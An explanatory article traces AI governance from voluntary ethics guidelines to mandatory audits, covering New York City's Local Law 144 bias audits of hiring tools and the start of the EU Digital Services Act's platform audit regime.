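# From voluntary AI ethics guidelines to mandatory audits in the 2020s

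## What did voluntary AI guidelines ask for, and what counts as a mandatory audit?

An AI ethics guideline is a statement of how people should build and use AI. Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies issued hundreds of them in the second half of the 2010s. Nearly all were voluntary, so an organisation that ignored one broke no law. In the 2020s several jurisdictions, including New York City and the European Union, passed laws that require an outside examination of certain AI systems or the companies that run them. Other governments imposed milder duties, such as requiring a company to check its own system, and some withdrew or postponed rules they had already passed.

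Lawyers call the voluntary texts *soft law*. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by the Brookings Institution, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant define it as a programme that "creates substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". Soft law includes principles, codes of conduct and technical standards. Ienca and Vayena (2020) note in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, that it can still influence decisions much as binding rules do.

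*Hardening* is the process of turning a voluntary expectation into an enforceable legal duty. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the London legal research institute BIICL, gives the EU's AI Act of 2024 as its main example and traces several of the Act's requirements to guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019.

### The wave of voluntary texts

The largest count comes from Arizona State University, where Gutierrez, Marchant and their colleagues looked for every AI soft-law programme that had appeared by the end of 2019 and found 634. The oldest dates from 2001, but only 20 appeared up to 2014, and about 90% came out between 2017 and 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, classifies 344 of the programmes as recommendations or strategies, 158 as sets of principles and 60 as standards. Only 16 were certification or similar voluntary schemes, the type best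 suited to outside checks.

Governments, as well as companies, wrote these voluntary rules. Public bodies alone created 36% of the programmes, and alliances of governments, companies and non-profits created another 21%. In the United States, companies acting alone led about 23% of programmes, roughly the same share as government, while in Europe they led hardly any.

Most of the programmes had no visible means of enforcement. Brookings found that about 30% publicly mention an enforcement or implementation mechanism. That figure is generous, because it counts a staff training course, a budget line or an internal committee as a mechanism, alongside third-party verification.

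In a smaller but more detailed review, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded what 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI asked for. Of these documents, 88% dated from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

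The agreement was mostly at the level of headings. Documents that called for transparency disagreed about what a developer should disclose: the source code, the data, the system's known limits, or simply the fact that it was using AI at all. Some of the demands also pulled against each other. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, for instance, but collecting them sits badly with giving people more control over their personal data. When Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise with 116 documents in early 2020, they again found broad agreement on generic principles and sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. (The three totals do not form a series. The Arizona team counted strategies and standards, whereas the 2020 review left out official standards and everything from intergovernmental bodies.)

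Some voluntary guidelines already proposed audits. Jobin and colleagues found that these proposals came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies tended to suggest technical fixes. Among the documents that proposed audits to guard against harm, the suggested auditors ranged from a company's internal units, customers or users to independent third parties and government agencies. The guidelines as a whole left it unclear who should enforce these measures.

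Soft law had advantages. Anna Jobin, lead author of the 2019 review, told Tech Monitor that it comes before hard law for new technologies because different groups can create it quickly and across national borders. Fear of legislation can also give it some force. *Soft law 2.0* cites the video-game publishers who set up their own ratings system to avoid government regulation. That example could also illustrate Ienca and Vayena's warning that companies have a conflict of interest in self-regulation and may promote it to avoid binding rules.

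### Two texts from 2019

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores recorded job interviews, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide which applicants a manager will meet. In 2019, two prominent texts were relevant to such a tool.

The first came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body made up mostly of wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 42 countries signed up to it at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation's five principles cover benefits for people and the planet, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency about how a system reaches its results, safety throughout a system's working life, and accountability.

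Under the transparency principle, an applicant the tool marked down should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors behind it. The principle does not specify who would hear the challenge or how soon.

In 2019, the accountability principle was a single sentence saying that those who develop or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of art". A vendor and a supermarket could each read that and conclude that the other was responsible. A 2024 revision added traceability and risk management, though much of the new wording had been in the safety principle since 2019. Neither version names anyone to check that developers and operators comply.

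The OECD says its Recommendations are not legally binding but express a political commitment, and that governments should do their best to carry them out. The follow-up in the 2019 text was a report from an OECD committee to the OECD's own Council after five years. That report covers governments and the usefulness of the text, so it would not cover the interview tool.

The EU's guidelines came closer to practice. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people in June 2018, and the group published its guidelines in April 2019, after a consultation on the draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it wanted more than another list of principles, because signing up to a voluntary text could "turn into an empty PR-exercise without concrete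 action". The guidelines therefore derive seven requirements from four ethical principles, then turn each requirement into questions that developers and users of AI can ask themselves.

The web page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, which cover human control over AI, technical safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. Organisations tried out the assessment questions in the second half of 2019, and the expert group issued the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The Commission calls it a self-assessment checklist.

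Suppose the interview tool passes 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women. The guidelines call for avoiding unfair bias but give no method for calculating a gap and no figure at which it becomes unfair, so two honest people could fill in the checklist for the same tool and reach opposite answers. The vendor answers the questions itself, may keep the answers private, and faces no penalty under the guidelines if they are wrong.

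The accountability requirement does mention auditability, which is easily misread as a requirement for an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, which depends on things such as documentation, data records and access to logs. Under this definition, a vendor that keeps good logs has an auditable tool even if nobody audits it.

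The expert group may not have been able to set much better numerical thresholds. It was writing for every use of AI at once, and a pass mark that made sense for job interviews would be meaningless for a spam filter. The supermarket was still subject to existing law, even without AI-specific rules. The guidelines listed compliance with that law first among the marks of trustworthy AI, and Angela Daly, a law scholar at Strathclyde University, pointed out to Tech Monitor that EU and UK law, including data protection and consumer protection, already applied to AI. But a rejected applicant in 2019 could not have used either text to demand an independent test of the tool against a known standard.

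### Audits and the checks that resemble them

Verma and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something complies with standards fixed in advance. An *independent audit*, more narrowly, is an examination by a party outside the audited organisation, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Four other kinds of check often go by the same name in public debate. Applied to the interview tool, they look like this:

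| Kind of check | Who carries it out | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Anyone with enough access to run the tool | A measurement, such as the gap in pass rates between men and women |
| Self-assessment | The vendor or the supermarket, on its own system | A completed checklist or internal finding, even where the law requires the check |
| Impact assessment | Usually the vendor or the supermarket | A written analysis of possible harms, for example to applicants with a speech impairment |
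| Conformity assessment | The vendor or an outside body, depending on the product | A showing, before sale, that the tool meets EU legal requirements |
| Independent audit | A party outside the organisation under audit | A reported conclusion on whether the tool or the company meets stated criteria |

In practice the categories overlap, because an audit often includes a model evaluation. If the vendor's engineers compute the two pass rates, they have evaluated the tool. An outside firm that takes those rates, checks that the underlying data are complete and concludes whether the tool meets a set standard has audited it, even though the arithmetic may be identical.

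Conformity assessment can resemble either an independent audit or a self-assessment. For some products, a *notified body*, an outside organisation authorised by an EU member state, carries out the assessment, which comes close to an independent audit. Where the provider does the work alone, the result is a self-assessment with legal weight. An impact assessment also differs from an audit because it is mainly meant to foresee harm, often before the tool has been used on any applicants. Its quality depends heavily on how hard its writers are willing to look for problems with their own project.

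Developers of the most capable AI models make a similar distinction. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, excluded broader AI auditing, general tests of model performance and assessments of regulatory compliance from its report on third-party assessments. The distinction matters because a company can invite outsiders to run one test of its choosing. The outsiders may be independent and their work useful, but the company has decided what they will examine.

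*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) asks for more than that. It defines an auditor as someone who verifies the company's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with access to non-public information. Such an audit covers the organisation as well as the product, a shift that Miles Brundage also argued for in an interview with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). For the interview tool, a product audit would examine the scores, while an audit of the vendor would check whether it retests the tool after every update and whether anyone there has the authority to hold back a version that does badly.

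Researchers use the word in another sense. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study that investigates a publicly used system for potentially harmful behaviour. He screened more than 500 papers and found 62 such studies, 21 of which dealt mainly with discrimination. The researchers typically work from outside, by writing programs that pose as users, collecting a system's outputs in bulk, or paying real users to try it. A research team could test the interview tool by sending in matched pairs of recordings that differ only in the sex of the speaker. The team would not need the vendor's permission, which makes this kind of audit hard to suppress, but the vendor would not have to provide data or reply to the team.

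Auditors also classify audits by the examiner's relation to the organisation being examined. In a *first-party* audit, the organisation examines itself, as when the vendor's internal audit team reviews the interview tool. Verma and colleagues value this because insiders can find faults before release, but they note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and rarely see the results. In a *second-party* audit, a customer examines its supplier, as when the supermarket sends its own specialists to the vendor before signing a contract. The supermarket has good reason to check whether the tool works, but may be less interested in how it treats rejected applicants. In a *third-party* audit, the examiner belongs to neither side.

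Some AI researchers call an audit second-party when the company hires the auditor, and reserve "third-party" for audits by examiners who have no contract with the company. Under that stricter usage, many audits that qualify as independent under the law would count as second-party, because the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

### What makes an audit regime mandatory

Five features together make a mandatory audit regime, and they give a common yardstick for laws that otherwise have little in common.

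1. *A binding duty.* The law obliges the vendor or the supermarket to have the audit done, and an authority can penalise a company that skips it. A promise in a company's AI principles does not count.
2. *An independent examiner.* Somebody outside the audited organisation does the work, without having built the tool or having a stake in its sales. Independence comes in degrees, and the fee is the usual weak point.
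3. *Stated criteria.* The auditor knows beforehand what to examine and against what. Tech Monitor put the difficulty well in its account of early AI auditing, asking what auditors were checking for when no binding framework for AI ethics existed.
4. *A report that reaches the public or a regulator.* If the findings go only to the company that paid for them, applicants and officials learn nothing.
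5. *A consequence for failing.* A bad result obliges the company to do something, such as repair the tool, stop using it or pay a fine.

A law or certification scheme can have only some of these features. A rule that makes the supermarket write an impact assessment and file it with a ministry creates a binding duty and a report, but no outside examiner. A voluntary certificate for hiring tools may have detailed criteria and a strict outside examiner, but the vendor doesn't have to apply for it. A law that keeps the tool off the market until the vendor declares that it meets listed requirements has criteria and a serious consequence, but involves no outsider.

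The third feature is harder to judge, because criteria may specify a method without specifying a result. A law might specify exactly how to calculate pass rates for men and women without limiting how far apart they may be. Two auditors would then produce the same figures for the same tool, which is an improvement on the checklist of 2020. But neither could say that the tool had failed, because the law would set no threshold for failure.

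So a duty to be audited is different from a duty to pass. A listed company must have its accounts audited, but it may lawfully publish audited accounts that show a terrible year. By contrast, a car that fails its roadworthiness test must be repaired before its owner can go on using it. If an audit law for hiring tools works like the accounting rule, a supermarket that skips the audit pays a fine, but one that publishes a report showing a 50% pass rate for men and 35% for women has complied with the audit law. The fine makes the duty to be audited binding, which is the first feature on the list, but it does not provide the fifth.

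The published figures may still have consequences under other laws. A rejected applicant could use them to sue under ordinary discrimination law, or a regulator could use them to open an investigation. In that case the audit law only supplies evidence, and its effect depends on whether anyone reads the report and has the means to sue.

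## What does New York City's bias audit law require, and what has it produced?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish the results, but the software doesn't have to pass. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 5, 2023. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with people who work on the audits, Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial machine-learning systems.

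### What an employer has to do

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official answers to common questions, the law covers jobs based at least part of the time at a New York City office and remote jobs attached to one. A supermarket filling such a job is covered if it uses a vendor's interview scores to decide which applicants a manager will meet. The law applies even if the manager makes the final decision, because screening also counts as an employment decision. Software that only searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply is exempt, because nobody has yet applied for a particular job.

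The supermarket then has three duties. It must make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. It must post a summary of the results, or a link to one, on the jobs pages of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. And it must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as one for a disability. The supermarket doesn't have to offer other applicants a human alternative, so those who distrust the software can usually only apply elsewhere.

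The law imposes no duties on vendors, the companies that build hiring software. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to jurisdiction, because the city can regulate employers within its borders but few vendors are likely to be based there. A vendor may still commission an audit using data pooled from many customers and share it with them. A customer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

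An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the vendor, was involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and anyone who is independent under these rules may do the audit.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't say whether violations are counted per tool, job posting or applicant, so employers can't easily work out what a breach would cost. The paper puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). Applicants can complain to the department but cannot sue under this law.

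The law sets no pass mark, although an obvious candidate was available. Since 1978, US regulators have used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. New York adopted the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

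The law therefore depends on publicity. Applicants are supposed to read the figures and avoid employers with bad ones, and employers and vendors are supposed to improve their tools to escape embarrassment or lawsuits. This cannot work unless employers post their audits, and they have to do so only if their software meets the legal definition of a covered tool.

### How the definition narrowed

The law grew out of an earlier campaign to open up the algorithms that the city government used. In early 2020 Laurie Cumbo, a council member, sponsored a bill that applied to private employers. The council passed it and left the detailed rules to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to CIO Dive, the department published a first draft in September 2022, held a public hearing in November, revised the draft in December, held a second hearing in January 2023, and then changed the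 text again. The final rule appeared in April 2023, after the start date had been delayed twice.

Most of the argument was about scope. Groves and colleagues read all 46 comments from the last round and attribute 13 to civil society organisations, seven to developers of hiring systems, six to employment law firms, four to audit firms and three to job platforms. Some of the researchers were among the civil society commenters. Labour unions were barely represented. Vendors and platforms generally found the draft too broad and burdensome, while civil society groups expected companies to find ways to avoid complying.

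The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion, and the rule defines that phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Civil society commenters repeatedly asked the department to drop the phrase, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The department kept it, as industry commenters had asked.

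A small change in weights can decide whether the law applies. Suppose the supermarket gives the interview score 40% of the weight in its decision, and a phone call and references 30% each. The tool needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. If the supermarket weights all three equally, the same software scoring the same applicants is outside the law. An outsider would have trouble telling which weights the supermarket uses, and applicants have no formal way to challenge what it says about them.

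A second gap in the definition is that it covers only software that sets its own weights for each input. Groves and colleagues note that a system with weights set by hand is therefore exempt, even if somebody chose them in order to discriminate.

It is harder to establish how far lobbying caused all this. The comments show that industry asked to keep the phrase, and it stayed. Groves and colleagues rely on interviewees who knew the drafting process for their claim that lobbying by vendors and large employers watered down the definition. They invited 42 people and interviewed 16, many of whom sold audits or related services and so lose business when the definition is narrow. Industry also didn't get everything it wanted. One platform proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team, but the department kept the independent auditor.

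Still, the auditors' account fits what they saw in their work. Several said the scope was too open to interpretation, and one said the first hurdle was persuading clients that an audit was worth the money.

### The calculation

For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who advance. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, which counts only ratios below 0.8 against an employer. If 35 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.7.

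The auditor repeats the calculation for seven race and ethnicity groups and for each combination of race and sex, which makes up to 23 ratios in all. The combinations can reveal disparities that the separate tables for race and sex miss. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women advance. Men and women both advance at a rate of 50%, as do Black and white applicants. Only the combined table shows that Black women advance at two-thirds the rate of Black men. The required tables do not cover age or disability.

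Applicants often don't state their sex or race. The department forbids auditors to guess, so they leave these people out of the calculation and report how many there were. Add to the first example 40 applicants of unknown sex, 10 of whom advance. The published ratio is still 0.8, but the real one depends on who the 40 are:

| Who the 40 unknown applicants are | Men who advance | Women who advance | Real impact ratio |
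|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| All men | 60 of 140 | 40 of 100 | 0.93 |
| The 10 who advance are men, the other 30 women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 130 | 0.56 |

In a real audit the uncertainty is greater, because the employer has to publish the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of possible selection rates. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advance, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's real selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). For the women in the example, the limits are 40 ÷ 140 and 80 ÷ 140, or 0.29 and 0.57. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. A reader of the published summary couldn't tell whether women do far worse than men or slightly better.

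Even with complete data, small groups can produce misleading impact ratios. If a tool gives ten applicants from one group the same 50% chance as everyone else, three or fewer of them will advance about 17% of the time, which puts the group's impact ratio at 0.6 or lower by chance alone. Large groups can produce the opposite error. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 41% give a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The department has not set a test of statistical significance to distinguish the two cases.

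Small groups can also distort every other group's ratio. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but in a pool of 200 people, a group of five makes up 2.5% and must be included. If four of those five advance, their 80% rate becomes the benchmark, and any group that advances at 50% gets a ratio of about 0.63. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that specialists traditionally choose the protected groups before they look at the data, and that using the group with the highest rate as the reference sent the test's validity "out the window".

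Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a supermarket, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, a perfect result. But if the supermarket interviews only the ten highest scorers, and they are eight men and two women, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

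Both figures are correct, but the law requires only the first. That figure would be a fair measure for an employer that interviewed the top half of its applicants, but it becomes less informative as the share interviewed shrinks. Employers using the same tool can set quite different cut-offs.

### Why so few employers post an audit

The largest systematic search for compliance took place about five months after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators pose as job seekers and search 391 employers' websites. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%). Groves and colleagues, searching less systematically, had found 19 audits, five of them from vendors that the law doesn't require to publish anything.

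Wright and colleagues argue that finding no audit for about 95% of employers doesn't show that those employers broke the law. They call the result *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer owed one. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the tool's score doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Other explanations do involve a breach: the employer may never have heard of the law, may be using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or may have had the audit done and kept it private.

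No reliable figure exists for how many New York employers use a covered tool, so researchers can count those that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate. The 5% might represent most of the employers required to publish or only a small fraction of them. Surveys suggest that AI tools are common in recruitment, but many schedule interviews or summarise résumés and may fall outside the law's definition. Groves and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more than a handful of audits from a city with thousands of employers. They are probably right, though this is an argument from plausibility. The shortage of audits also counts against the law as much as against employers, since a definition that exempts nearly everyone would leave applicants in the same position as widespread evasion.

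Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 could invite a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues note that such a case can cost far more than the maximum fine under Local Law 144. No federal agency has promised leniency to employers that publish. An employer that expects bad numbers may do better to give the score a little less weight and declare itself exempt, or to risk the fine.

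If employers do reason this way, the published audits will show better results than audits of all the tools would. Wright and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why nearly all the ratios they collected were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues put the figure for that study at 96% of 386 ratios.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central register and employers put the documents on careers pages, in privacy policies or in individual job adverts. Some employers or auditors posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results unless somebody had saved a copy. The team collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type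 of job as one audit.

The reports came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry survey found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The gap between the two percentages overstates the case against employers, since tracking software does not necessarily rank or reject applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8. If 4% of ratios fell below that line at random, about six in ten audits with 23 ratios each would include at least one of them. All the low ratios came from tables that compared groups by race, or by race and sex combined, where groups are smaller than in the tables comparing only men with women and chance matters more. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio,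 a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group, while the rest showed few clear trends. An impact ratio below 0.8 is a reason to examine a tool more closely, but the published summaries rarely contain enough information to do so.

Missing data is the largest obstacle. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Using their widest-range calculation on the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being tested, which the researchers concede is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure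 is the better guide to a typical audit, though people who withhold their race or sex may well differ from those who state it.

The law lets an auditor use *test data*, which is any data other than records of real applicants, when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The department chose not to set standards for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. About 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell whether another 9% did. One auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the resulting ratios had no connection to the tool. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

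Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets employers pool these records, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and a reader often can't tell. Gerchick and colleagues found largely identical results in audits posted by different companies. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published figures from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. The rules may well permit this. But a pooled figure doesn't show someone applying to JetBlue what happens to JetBlue's applicants, and it can hide an employer with a much harsher cut-off than the others.

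Some of the defects were clear breaches of the rules. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Most of these cases seem to come from disagreement about which groups may serve as the benchmark. If a group of five people has the highest rate, an auditor may attribute that to chance and divide by a larger group's rate instead, giving the group of five a ratio of, for example, 1.6. This may be statistically sensible, but it means that two auditors could publish different ratios from the same data, which a fixed formula was supposed to prevent.

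The interviews by Groves and colleagues help explain the poor quality. The law puts the duty on employers, who often depend on vendors for the data. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles and described having to be aggressive to get records from them. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers. The first auditor also said that, because the guidance includes so little about sampling, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that "would give stellar results". Some auditors inferred applicants' sex or race from their names, which the department forbids. One client with no data on gender had assumed an even split because the US population is about half male.

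The auditors' independence was also doubtful. Some early audits were done inside the employer, on the reasoning that another department counted as independent, though the official guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer. Many auditors already had a relationship with the company they audited, and several sold it advice on data or governance alongside the audit. Two interviewees pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Others argued that working closely with a client had improved its records and so made a better audit possible. That may be true of the records, but an auditor who has helped prepare the data is partly checking its own work.

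The law does not define what counts as passing an audit, so companies have drawn their own conclusions, which readers could easily take as proof that the tools are fair. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which most applicants' data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants for any group.

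Some employers also seem to have stopped publishing annual audits. The researchers could find 2024 successors for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tools, in which case they had no further obligation, or they may have skipped the audit, and only the department could find out which.

### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit concluding that the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 information and complaints line, and re-examined a set of cases that the department had already reviewed.

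The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The test calls suggest one reason. By the account of DLA Piper, 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not go into the system as complaints about hiring tools, and the department had not looked into why it heard so little. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and carried out about a fifth of the reports in the 2025 study. It stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

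The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They attributed the difference to the department's failure to use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential problems, so some may not have been violations. But such a large difference on the same material is good evidence that the department's review was superficial.

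All 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison therefore covers only the quality of posted audits and can't be used to estimate how many other employers should have posted one. Because the department's review was limited to these companies, an employer that posted nothing was less likely to attract the city's attention than one that posted a flawed audit, which is a poor incentive under a law that depends on publication.

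The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. Null compliance gives the first claim some support, because a missing audit doesn't prove a violation and the law's definition may exempt most tools. But the department would have seen little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers were complying, because applicants can hardly report a tool they don't know about, most of the test complaints were misrouted, and the department's own review had missed most of what the Comptroller's auditors saw.

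The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools where needed. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it did not rule out reviewing selected cases.

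These refusals matter because an employer that posts nothing and tells applicants nothing is unlikely to prompt a complaint. Sources disagree about whether the department can pursue such employers without one. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. The auditors tried this approach themselves by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using covered tools.

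Few penalties seem to have followed in the first two years. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025. The Comptroller's auditors said such actions were rare and lacked follow-up to check that the employer had corrected the problem.

The department has since become more forceful. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over as commissioner around the start of 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's November client alert, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* in October 2026. His early priorities have included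 algorithmic decisions and worker protection, but also pricing and subscriptions. It remains unclear whether the department opened a case or fined anyone under Local Law 144 in 2026. For New York City, an August briefing for employers on workplace AI by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, still singled out the Comptroller's audit from December 2025.

The text of the law also appears to be unchanged. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the original conditions. But the page also still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, so it is out of date and only weak evidence that the law hasn't changed. Meanwhile, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated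 hiring tools, affect employees.

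## How are Europe's largest online platforms audited, and what have the audits found?

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement applies to services that have at least about 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated as very large. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the companies on the Commission's list include Meta, Google, X, TikTok, AliExpress, Booking.com and Pornhub.

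Platform auditors in the EU must decide whether the company complied with each obligation under the law, unlike auditors of hiring tools in New York, who report a ratio without judging it. The company must publish the auditors' conclusions.

### One yearly cycle

Suppose a video app's recommender system, the software that chooses what to show next, keeps offering extreme dieting videos to teenagers who have watched one or two. Article 34 of the Act requires the company to look for such problems itself once a year. Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the company must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Peers lists the categories of risk: illegal content, human rights, elections and public security, gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.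 Article 35 then requires the company to take proportionate and effective measures, such as capping the number of dieting videos in a row.

Under Article 37, the company chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a law-journal study of the rules and the first 19 reports, sets out the conditions. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years running. (New York has no ban on selling advice alongside an audit.) The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and algorithmic systems, and may not interfere with the choice of samples.

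The audit covers the risk assessment, the measures against the risks, and the Act's other duties of care, such as handling complaints, explaining removals and labelling advertisements. It also covers any voluntary code of conduct that the company has signed under the Act. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the company complies, "negative" if it doesn't, or "positive with comments". According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the last means that the company complies but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements.

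To give any of these conclusions, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. An auditor who can't reach it gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, meaning no conclusion on that obligation, and must explain why in detail. A negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative.

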